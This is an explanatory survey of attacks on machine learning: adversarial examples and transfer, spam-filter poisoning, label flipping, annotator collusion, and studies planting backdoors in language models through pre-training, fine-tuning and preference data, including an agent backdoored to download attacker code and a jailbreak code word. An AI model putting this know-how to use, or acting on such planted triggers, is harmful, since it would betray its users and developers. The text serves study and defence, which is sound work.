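### Features that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues argue that such patterns are useful for the task. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input x, adjusted so that its average is zero. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

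A feature can be useful without being robust. Ears and tails help identify a dog, and removing them would visibly change the photograph. A faint texture across the whole picture might predict "dog" just as well, but an attacker could reverse it without anyone noticing.

To find out whether real datasets contain features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

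They picked the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule, such as changing every dog to a cat. The two datasets were CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
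| Altered pictures, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from visible shapes would call every dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the faint alterations that also holds for real cats.

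Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove such features from the data. They replaced each training picture with an unrelated one, altered until an adversarially trained network represented it in much the same way as the original. The substitutes mostly contained the features that this attack-resistant network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When the researchers made the substitutes with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both new networks were trained in the same way, so the difference came from the data.

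In a 2019 discussion of these results in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh asked whether the altered pictures might contain traces of visible features that matched the new labels. He found that such traces could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. His objection is weaker for the fixed rule, under which the visible features point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the formal definition is too loose, since a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can satisfy it. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that their networks could not have learned to classify ordinary pictures from such mixtures.

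Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues claim that useful but fragile features exist, and that models will remain vulnerable as long as training does nothing to discourage their use. Because of Nakkiran's result, they don't claim that these features are the only cause of adversarial examples.

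People may perceive these features better than the paper suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the results, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

Researchers have not settled on one explanation for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mention another recent proposal, that the inputs a network confidently assigns to a concept vary in many more ways than the inputs a person would accept. These explanations could all be partly right.

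### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often works on another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST digits, one with adversarial training and one without. The network without it misclassified 40.9% of the digits altered to mislead the other.

If models learn useful but fragile features, it is unsurprising that an attack made for one model can also mislead another. The features belong to the data, so two developers who train on similar data will probably end up with models that rely on some of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network architectures on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, which they had altered using a network called ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these pictures were presumably picking up the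 same features as ResNet-50. Ordinary networks with those architectures were also easier to mislead with attacks made for ResNet-50.

The result is a correlation across only five architectures. Nakkiran's examples, which he designed not to transfer, also support it, because other networks could learn nothing useful from them.

Transfer makes up for an attacker's lack of access. A customer who cannot inspect the shop's abuse filter could train his own on similar emails, search for a wording that gets past it, and send the shop only that wording. The shop would never see his failed attempts. Keeping the filter's parameters secret would therefore protect it less than one might expect, although transfer is only a tendency and the attack might fail.

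### Learning a rare pattern from 250 documents

Evasion attacks exploit what a model has already learned, while poisoning attacks exploit how readily it learns. Large language models can learn a pattern from very few examples. This helps them learn facts that appear on only a handful of web pages, but it also means an attacker may need only a few pages to poison a model.

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data the attacker controlled, for example 0.1%. Larger models need more data, so the same share amounts to more text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

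Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The team, which included people from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models got more training data, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They intended this backdoor to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

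Perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, was the measure of the effect. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

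The rest of the training data probably explains why the shop's abuse filter failed to learn from two courteous but abusive emails, while a language model learns from 250 documents among many millions. Thousands of ordinary complaints resembled the two emails and outweighed their effect on the filter. The trigger phrase occurs nowhere in the clean documents, so a model can learn what follows it without getting anything else wrong. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text, but they leave this for others to investigate.

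They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In one experiment, they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

The result is limited because producing gibberish or switching language is a simple behaviour, and many of the largest current models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The backdoors were also fairly easy to remove. Training a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack's success rate below 30%. Similar training brought the rate almost to zero for Pythia, an open model poisoned during pre-training. A developer who did not know what the attacker had planted would find it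 harder to choose suitable examples.

### Later poisoning experiments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. In one version of the backdoor, the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, so the attacker would not have to plant anything while the agent was in use.

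The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text and kept all later training clean. They gave the 4-billion-parameter agent 32 tries at each request that contained such a path. The agent issued the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and in about half of all tries. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, it issued the command at least once in 32 tries for only 10.5% of requests. The agent did as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

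The backdoor survived instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which makes poisoning look more serious. But it also looks harder, because a share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents here. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every model size that Hu and colleagues tried, and with 2,500 it was at most 1.4%.

It isn't clear whether a constant number of documents is enough for this kind of backdoor. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the larger one, which had also seen more clean text. The gap may be partly chance, because these were single runs and results varied a great deal between repeated runs in the main experiment. For now, the figure of 250 applies to simple behaviours like those Souly and colleagues planted.

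Evidence on model size is mixed too. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison without a trigger, using public discussion posts that favoured one of two competing names. After pre-training, the effect was about the same at every model size. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Clean tuning may correct a general preference more easily than a rule about a rare phrase, though nobody has compared the two in the same models.

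Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had produced for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

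Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. Every poisoned example includes both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so it is impossible to tell from those examples alone which of the two goes with German. Training favours the number task, but the clean examples include the same task with no link to German, so only the name can account for the German.

The effect also occurs outside language models. In one digit classifier, 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner caused 9.8% of other patched digits to be misread as the attacker intended. Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training data raised that to 60.5%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is.

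The share of poisoned data does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder and colleagues mixed corrupted text into the pre-training data of several language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the share of corrupted text and a is not a whole number.

This is surprising because Halder and colleagues also prove that in a smooth learning problem with a well-defined best solution, the exponent a should normally be 2, so a hundredth of the poison would do a ten-thousandth of the damage. In a simplified model where rare examples carry much of the information, the exponent can be as low as ½ for one plausible setting, and a hundredth of the poison still does a tenth of the damage. They hypothesize that this result extends to real language models.

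### Superhuman players with blind spots

The board game Go offers a test of whether these weaknesses disappear as systems get better at their tasks. Unlike a CV screener, which has no complete specification of a good CV, a Go program has rules that determine who has won, and it can play as many practice games against itself as its developers' computing budget allows. Programs trained this way play far better than any human.

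KataGo is a Go program, released in 2019, that many enthusiasts and professionals use to practise and to analyse games. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs won without playing strong Go, by steering games towards KataGo's blind spots. As far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited these blind spots in three years of public use.

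This fits the difference between average and worst-case performance. A program that practises against itself trains mostly on positions that arise between strong players, and it becomes very good at those. An opponent willing to play strangely can steer the game into other positions. This also means a missing specification can't be the only reason learning systems have such weaknesses.

Developers and researchers have tried to fix the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) refers to two of these efforts, the adversarial training of KataGo itself and ResTNet, a defence that uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A Reddit post about KataGo claimed only that the program should now be "partially resistant" to cyclic groups, chains of stones that close into a ring. If a repaired program beat the old adversary, that would show it had lost one blind spot.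 To find out whether it has others, someone has to train a new adversary against it. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

### How robust image classifiers are now

For years, a public leaderboard called RobustBench has tracked progress in defending image classifiers. It tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods. In the best-known category, the attacks may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

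*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with conventional ones, reports 98 models in this category, published between 2018 and 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the scores of two of them. Under attack, a model trained with a fast method from 2020 classified 43.21% of pictures correctly, and a model from 2023 classified 70.69% correctly. *Auto-ART* calls the 2023 model state of the art, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks it fifth on the leaderboard, so the best score must be somewhat higher.

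That is real progress, since an ordinary network gets almost every picture wrong under attacks like these. However, the 2023 model still misclassifies nearly three in ten pictures under attack, even though the task has only ten classes. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% right on the same task without an attack.

The scores also apply only to the kind of change that the test allows. *Auto-ART* tried attacks under other limits, such as a limit on the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel, and reports that this exposes failures that a test with one limit misses. Stickers on a stop sign fall outside the 3% limit because they completely change a few parts of the picture and leave the rest as it was.

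## How can the labelling of training data be attacked?

Some labels come from paid annotators, who sort emails, pictures or files into categories, and others come from users who press a "report spam" button. An attacker who can supply labels may supply false ones, which is called label flipping. An attacker who can't may use clean-label poisoning, which relies on examples that damage the model even though people label them correctly. An early demonstration used a spam filter.

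### A dictionary sent as spam

SpamBayes is a filter that learns from emails marked as spam or as legitimate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked it by sending it spam. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of the emails, but the filter always learns from them as spam, which is the correct label.

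SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the training set has N_S spam emails and N_H legitimate ones, and a word occurs in n_S of the spam emails and n_H of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is:

score = (n_S / N_S) ÷ (n_S / N_S + n_H / N_H)

The filter makes the scores of words that were rare in its training data less extreme, then combines the scores of the words that best distinguish spam from legitimate email into one score for the whole email. By default, it labels an email legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

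The attacker puts an entire dictionary into every email. Imagine a training set with 5,000 emails of each kind, in which a supplier's name occurs in five legitimate emails and no spam. The name's raw spam score is 0. After 101 attack emails containing the name, its score is 0.95. The attack has less effect on common words. If "meeting" occurs in 1,000 legitimate emails and 50 spam ones, the same attack raises its score only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack therefore works mainly through unusual words, and an organisation's real mail contains many of them.

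In the experiment, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 others, so that the attacker controlled 1% of the messages, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. This version of the attack used 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. They did more damage than a standard English dictionary because they included slang and misspellings.

The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests. The attack emails were so long that when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A simple limit on length would have stopped them, although Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to such checks.

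They also tried a smaller attack, aimed at a single future email. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam mentioning a rival's name, products and staff, so that the rival's bid lands in the customer's spam folder. With 300 such emails and a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of targets. That percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

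One defence was to measure the harm each email would do before letthe filter learn from it. The researchers trained a small filter with and without the suspect email and compared its mistakes on 50 other emails. This test rejected every dictionary email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not distinguish emails aimed at a rival's bid from ordinary spam. Those emails harm the filtering of a message that has not arrived yet, so the 50 test emails may show no damage.

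### Pictures with nothing wrong in the label

A person who opened one of the dictionary emails would notice something odd, but an attacker can hide changes to a picture more easily. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method called feature collision, which, like adversarial examples, exploits the gap between human and machine perception. The attacker picks a target, such as a particular photograph of a cat that he wants the model to label "dog". He then slightly alters a picture of a dog until a network represents it internally in much the same way as the cat. An honest annotator sees a dog and labels it "dog". A model trained on this picture learns to link that internal pattern to the label "dog", and may then give the cat photograph the same label.

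Having more people check the label would not help, because the label is right. However, researchers have tested most of these targeted attacks only on images, where an attacker can make tiny changes to each pixel. There is less evidence for other kinds of data, but Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who planted clean-label backdoors in malware detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

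### Spammers who press "not spam"

Gmail's users also label mail, so a spammer with a Gmail account can try to corrupt the filter by sending himself spam and reporting it as legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written by the leader of Google's anti-abuse research team, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this on a massive scale. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

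Bursztein does not say how many false reports there were or whether any of the attempts worked. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar efforts against Gmail but place them around 2016, and write that the attackers sent millions of emails. They may mean other campaigns, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Google advises limiting how many examples each user can contribute to the training set, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. This makes an attack more expensive. But Bursztein observes that limits on how often each account can post or test a filter have contributed to a black market in accounts, and a spammer could buy accounts there to get around a limit on reports.

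He also recommends running a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and launching it only if it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal content. Those checks should catch a general shift in the filter, but they would probably miss an attack on a rival's bid, for the same reason that the test on 50 emails did.

False reports can also harm innocent people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to bring down the CNN app's ranking in app stores. Bursztein advises against tying penalties directly to user reports. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake approval arranged it, because attackers sometimes boost other people's content to get them punished.

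### Choosing which labels to flip

Learning algorithms tolerate a fair number of careless labelling mistakes because errors in one direction tend to cancel errors in the other, but an attacker can choose mistakes that all push in the same direction. The support vector machine, a classifier that predates today's large neural networks, illustrates the difference. It places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, and penalizes examples that end up too close to the boundary or on the wrong side.

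In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov looked for the most harmful training example an attacker could add. They copied an example from one class, gave it the other class's label, and then altered it step by step in whichever direction raised the classifier's error on other data. They updated the classifier after every step because the altered example moves its boundary.

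An attacker may be able to change the labels in a training set but not the examples themselves. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, a 2011 conference paper, was a preliminary study of this case. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that deliberately chosen label flips succeeded even against learners trained to be robust. It adds that flipping labels leaves no strange-looking examples for the victim to notice.

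Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, compared careful ways of choosing which labels to flip with simpler ones on five public datasets, using 500 training examples at a time. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the error rate hardly reached 30%. When they chose the flips to do damage, it came close to 50%, which is no better than random guessing. On a small artificial dataset, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error rate from 2.5% to 21.75%.

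There are more than 10^27 ways to choose 20 labels out of 200, so the researchers needed shortcuts. One shortcut favours examples that the classifier trained on correct labels gets clearly right, since a false label there forces a large correction. It also coordinates the flips in the two classes so that together they rotate the decision boundary.

These results are worst-case because Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the system and its training data. They left less informed attackers for later work. A contractor at the imaginary shop sees only the emails in her own queue, so she could not run these calculations on the whole training set.

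### Tampering that a self-test misses

*Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2017) describes a simpler attack, in which the damage does not show up in the victim's own test. Kegelmeyer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, trained a classifier on 500 examples of product inspection data labelled "pass" or "fail". The classifier was a collection of decision trees that vote on each product.

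Developers often estimate a model's accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the training data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. When Kegelmeyer flipped labels at random, nearly 200 of the 500 had to be wrong before accuracy on new products dropped noticeably. The cross-validation score fell with far fewer wrong labels, because the wrong labels could not be predicted from the data. A developer would have noticed the problem before it did much harm.

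Kegelmeyer then sorted the training examples into groups of similar products and flipped every label in one group before moving on to the next. After 100 flips, accuracy on new products had fallen to about 60%, while cross-validation still gave an estimate of about 90%.

This happened because the flipped labels were now consistent. If every scratched lens in the data has the label "pass", the trees learn that scratched lenses pass. The lenses left out for testing have the same false label, so the test counts the error as correct. Comparing each label with those of similar examples would fail too, because those labels are also wrong. The shop could avoid this only by testing the model on examples whose labels came from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

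The experiment covers one dataset and one type of model, and the article gives only approximate figures. The drop is also larger than expected from false labels on a fifth of the data, so the damage apparently spread beyond the groups Kegelmeyer had altered, though he does not explain how. Still, the attack needed only access to the training data and a way to group it, with no knowledge of the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues describe later attacks that flip labels within one part of a population, which also require very little knowledge of the model.

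### Three votes on each email

The shop could ask three contractors to label each email and go with the majority. Suppose that 10% of a large pool of labellers are hostile and always give the same wrong answer, that the other 90% are always right, and that the shop assigns emails at random. Hostile labellers win an email if they hold two or three of its votes:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

2.8% of the final labels are wrong, compared with 10% if one person labels each email. Five votes per email reduce the share further, but the improvement shrinks as the number of hostile labellers grows.

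| Hostile share of labellers | Wrong majorities with three votes | Wrong majorities with five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Attackers can't choose which emails make up the 2.8% when emails are assigned at random, but they can if labellers pick their own work from a list. Two colluders who both take the same email then win the vote 2–1 every time, even if they are the only dishonest labellers among thousands. With five votes they need a third colluder, which is only slightly harder to arrange. The shop would gain more from assigning emails at random than from paying for two more votes.

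Random assignment in turn depends on the shop knowing who its labellers are. If an online marketplace has 19 honest workers and one attacker with a single account, the attacker can never win a vote of three. But if he opens 19 accounts, he controls half of all accounts and wins half of all votes. Checking workers' identities therefore protects the labels.

Voting does not help when honest contractors make the same mistake. A sender who knows how they think could get a false label without bribing anyone, by writing an abusive email that reads like an ordinary complaint. All three contractors might label it harmless.

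### Hidden test items and reputations

Another common check is to mix in items whose correct labels the employer already knows. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 emails in a contractor's queue are hidden tests. A careless contractor who mislabels 10% of her emails at random will fail about five tests, and her chance of passing all 50 is about 0.5% (0.9^50).

A hostile contractor might mislabel ten of the 1,000 emails. If he picks them without knowing which are tests, he has about a 60% chance of avoiding every test (0.95^10), and one failure out of 50 would look like an ordinary mistake. If he mislabels only emails that mention a particular courier, and none of the tests mention it, he will pass every test. To catch him, the shop would need tests on the subject he is targeting, which it doesn't know.

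Reputation scores have a similar weakness. The hostile contractor is right 99% of the time and the careless one 90% of the time, so a shop that gives more weight to reliable labellers would trust the hostile one more. If the scores measure how often a contractor agrees with the majority, two colluders can also damage an honest contractor's reputation by outvoting her, because the shop would record the mistake as hers.

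These checks are still worth having because they catch careless labelling and force an attacker to submit fewer false labels, though a few well-chosen ones may be enough for the attack to work.

### When the labels come from outside

The shop may never meet its contractors. It might pay a labelling company, which hires a subcontractor, which finds workers online. The instructions pass down this chain and the labels come back up. Somebody at any stage could alter either, and the shop would see only the finished file.

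If the instructions leak, attackers outside the chain benefit too. Good instructions explain how to decide borderline cases, so a sender who has read them can write emails that honest contractors will label the way he wants. A leak that includes the test items is worse, because a dishonest contractor can then label those correctly and mislabel the others. Votes and tests don't help if an attacker breaks in and edits the stored labels, because he changes them after those checks are done. He could then flip the labels on whole groups of similar examples, as Kegelmeyer did.

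Contractors may also save time by pasting each email into a language model, though it is unclear how many paid annotators do this in 2026. The practice weakens majority voting. Suppose each of the three labellers is wrong about 5% of emails. If they make their errors independently, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three copy the answer of the same model, and it has the same error rate, the majority is wrong 5% of the time and the shop sees no disagreements that could alert it to the errors. An attacker who finds a wording that misleads the model also gets all three votes.

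Developers who openly use language models as annotators face the same problem, but unlike developers who believe they have bought labels from three people, they know that the labels share a source.

Sometimes a classifier's training data comes from the people it is supposed to detect. Xiao and colleagues mention websites that connect paying customers with people willing to run spam campaigns on social networks. Researchers have used data from these sites to train classifiers that detect this activity, but the sites' administrators have an obvious reason to pollute the data.

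Provenance records can help with some of this. The shop could record who labelled each email, when, and under which version of the instructions, and could protect the record cryptographically so that any later change to the labels shows. The record would not expose a contractor who lied in the first place. It would mainly help against her after the shop found out that she was dishonest, when the shop could use it to remove all her labels and then retrain the filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related technique, poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

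A firm that buys a finished model often has no such record. In a 2023 talk, Kegelmeyer advised buyers to insist on the training data and full access to the model's parameters, and then to inspect the system. He added that tools for this were scarce.

### Telling sabotage from carelessness

A single false label doesn't show why someone gave it. A Gmail user who marks an advertisement as "not spam" may be a spammer, may have pressed the wrong button, or may like the advertisement. Google could identify the four attempted attacks on Gmail because they involved an enormous number of false reports. An attacker who needs only a few false labels would leave no such pattern.

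The documented attacks are therefore probably a biased sample, limited to those large or clumsy enough to be noticed. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning. The first is the campaigns against Gmail. In the second, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day in 2016. The third took place at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, where somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified.

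In all three cases the attackers were members of the public, not hired annotators, and they supplied material to a system that kept learning from it. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because an attacker needs some control over training. A service that learns from its users gives that control to anyone with an account. An annotator has more direct control over labels, but she usually has to be hired first, and her employer may know her name.

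## How can ratings and preference judgements be attacked?

Preference comparisons are harder to check than labels. A supervisor who doubts a contractor's label can read the email and see whether it is abusive, but two honest raters can disagree about which of two replies is better without either having made a mistake. Developers therefore expect plenty of disagreement, so a dishonest judgement stands out less.

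### How votes become a score

Reward models usually get their scores r from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Written out in full, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, here −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which brings the predicted chances as close to the votes as possible.

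Suppose the imaginary shop has 100,000 comparisons, each between a reply that pays a refund the shop doesn't owe and a reply that politely declines. All honest raters prefer the second. An attacker flips 1,000 of the labels, so those comparisons now favour paying. The gap that best fits the votes is the logarithm of their ratio:

r(pay) − r(decline) = ln(1,000 ÷ 99,000) ≈ −4.6

The reward model now predicts a 1% chance that a rater would prefer paying to declining. Training on its scores would still push the assistant firmly towards declining, so the attacker has achieved almost nothing.

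The attacker does much better if he casts all 1,000 of his votes on prompts that contain a trigger, such as an odd phrase, because there are few or no honest votes on those prompts to counter his.

| Prompts on which he votes | His votes | Honest votes on such prompts | Fitted gap | Predicted preference for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 1,000 | 99,000 | −4.6 | 1% |
| With a phrase honest customers also use | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
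| With a phrase honest customers hardly use | 1,000 | 10 | +4.6 | 99% |
| With a phrase nobody else uses | 1,000 | 0 | No upper limit | Approaches 100% |

In the last row, a larger gap always fits the votes better, so the result depends on when training stops.

The example assumes that honest raters are unanimous, that every comparison involves the same two replies, and that training finds the best fit. Its most doubtful assumption is that the reward model scores prompts with the phrase separately from all others, since a real reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones. The assumption of unanimity matters less. If honest raters preferred paying a quarter of the time, the attacker's 1,000 scattered votes would move the gap from −1.10 to −1.06.

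### An annotator with a code word

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried the trigger version on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The dataset's annotators wrote their own prompts and chose the less harmful of two answers to each. A dishonest annotator could therefore add a code word to her own harmful requests and vote for the more harmful answer. The researchers simulated this by adding the word to some prompts and swapping their labels.

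A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the clean data, scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, this accuracy fell to 42.5% on prompts with the code word. With 10% of the data poisoned, it fell to 27.2%, about what one would expect if the code word reversed all the model's preferences. Accuracy on prompts without the code word stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

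It was harder to carry the backdoor over from the reward model to the finished assistant. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage, where the annotator can't label the model's answers herself. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only when about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000, were poisoned. They thought this was probably impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning 3% was enough if training went through the prompts twice, or if the attacker targeted only requests about murder.

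They also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, including the code word, during reinforcement learning. They did not test using fresh prompts at that stage, which would probably make the attack harder because the model would rarely or never train on prompts containing the code word.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training makes each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, as measured against a frozen copy of the model. DPO therefore lacks the stage that resisted Rando and Tramèr's attack.

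*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to poison 22 open models. The attacker has more access than a dishonest annotator because he can also rewrite the answers. In one attack, he inserted the name of a company, a politician or a political topic into the preferred answers in 3% of the comparisons, and added a short everyday question to those prompts as a trigger. Averaged over four such names, the trigger raised the share of answers mentioning the name by 82 percentage points in one 14-billion-parameter model, and by less than one point in one 9-billion-parameter model.

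Fu and colleagues could not explain this range, though they suspect differences in pre-training data and training methods. Model size did not reliably predict the increase. In one family of models, it was 8 points for the smallest, 78 for a model with 14 billion parameters, and 54 for one with 32 billion. In another family, the larger model was more resistant. A shop therefore could not tell from tests on one model how easily somebody could poison another.

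The effect depended heavily on the trigger. For one model and one company name, adding "please" to the prompt raised mentions by 7 points, while adding an out-of-place phrase about saving energy raised them by 94. This is consistent with the Bradley–Terry example, since honest prompts presumably contain "please" far more often than the energy phrase. The fit isn't perfect, because the ordinary word "think" raised mentions by 57 points.

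Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the share. In the curve for an 8-billion-parameter model and the name Tesla, each additional percentage point makes mentions about four times as frequent, so an additional tenth of a point makes them only about 15% more frequent. The curves therefore suggest that a minimal amount of poison does not change a model substantially, although Fu and colleagues conclude that it can.

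### A trigger that is a kind of message

A developer can search for a code word, but in Fu and colleagues' experiments a trigger could also work through its meaning. They poisoned comparisons whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those giving 2022 or 2023 clean. One model's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. The model scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, neither of which was in the training data, so it had apparently learned a rule about later years.

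In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) built on this idea with a backdoor triggered by angry users. They used a language model to generate more than 5,000 angry remarks, chose a representative set, attached them to violent requests in the training data, and flipped the labels to favour the harmful answer. The attacker must be able to edit prompts and labels but needs no knowledge of the model or training settings.

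With 1% of the comparisons poisoned, a model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests that came with angry remarks it had not seen before. The researchers also poisoned a copy of the model with a single code word, which taught it nothing about anger, and that copy gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the same requests. The models were not very safe to begin with, and perhaps a third of the 71.7% comes from the link with anger. With 10% poisoned, the figures were 85.6% and 51.2%.

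Dutta and colleagues repeated the attack with PPO in place of DPO. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the success rate on new angry remarks was 61.7% with DPO and 57.3% with PPO when 1% of the data was poisoned, and 76.0% and 69.2% when 10% was. PPO weakened the attack slightly, but much less than in the 2023 experiments, where poisoning below 3% did not survive it. The two sets of results are hard to compare, because Dutta and colleagues concentrated the poison on violent requests and measured harm differently. Still, their results give developers reason not to count on reinforcement learning to remove poison.

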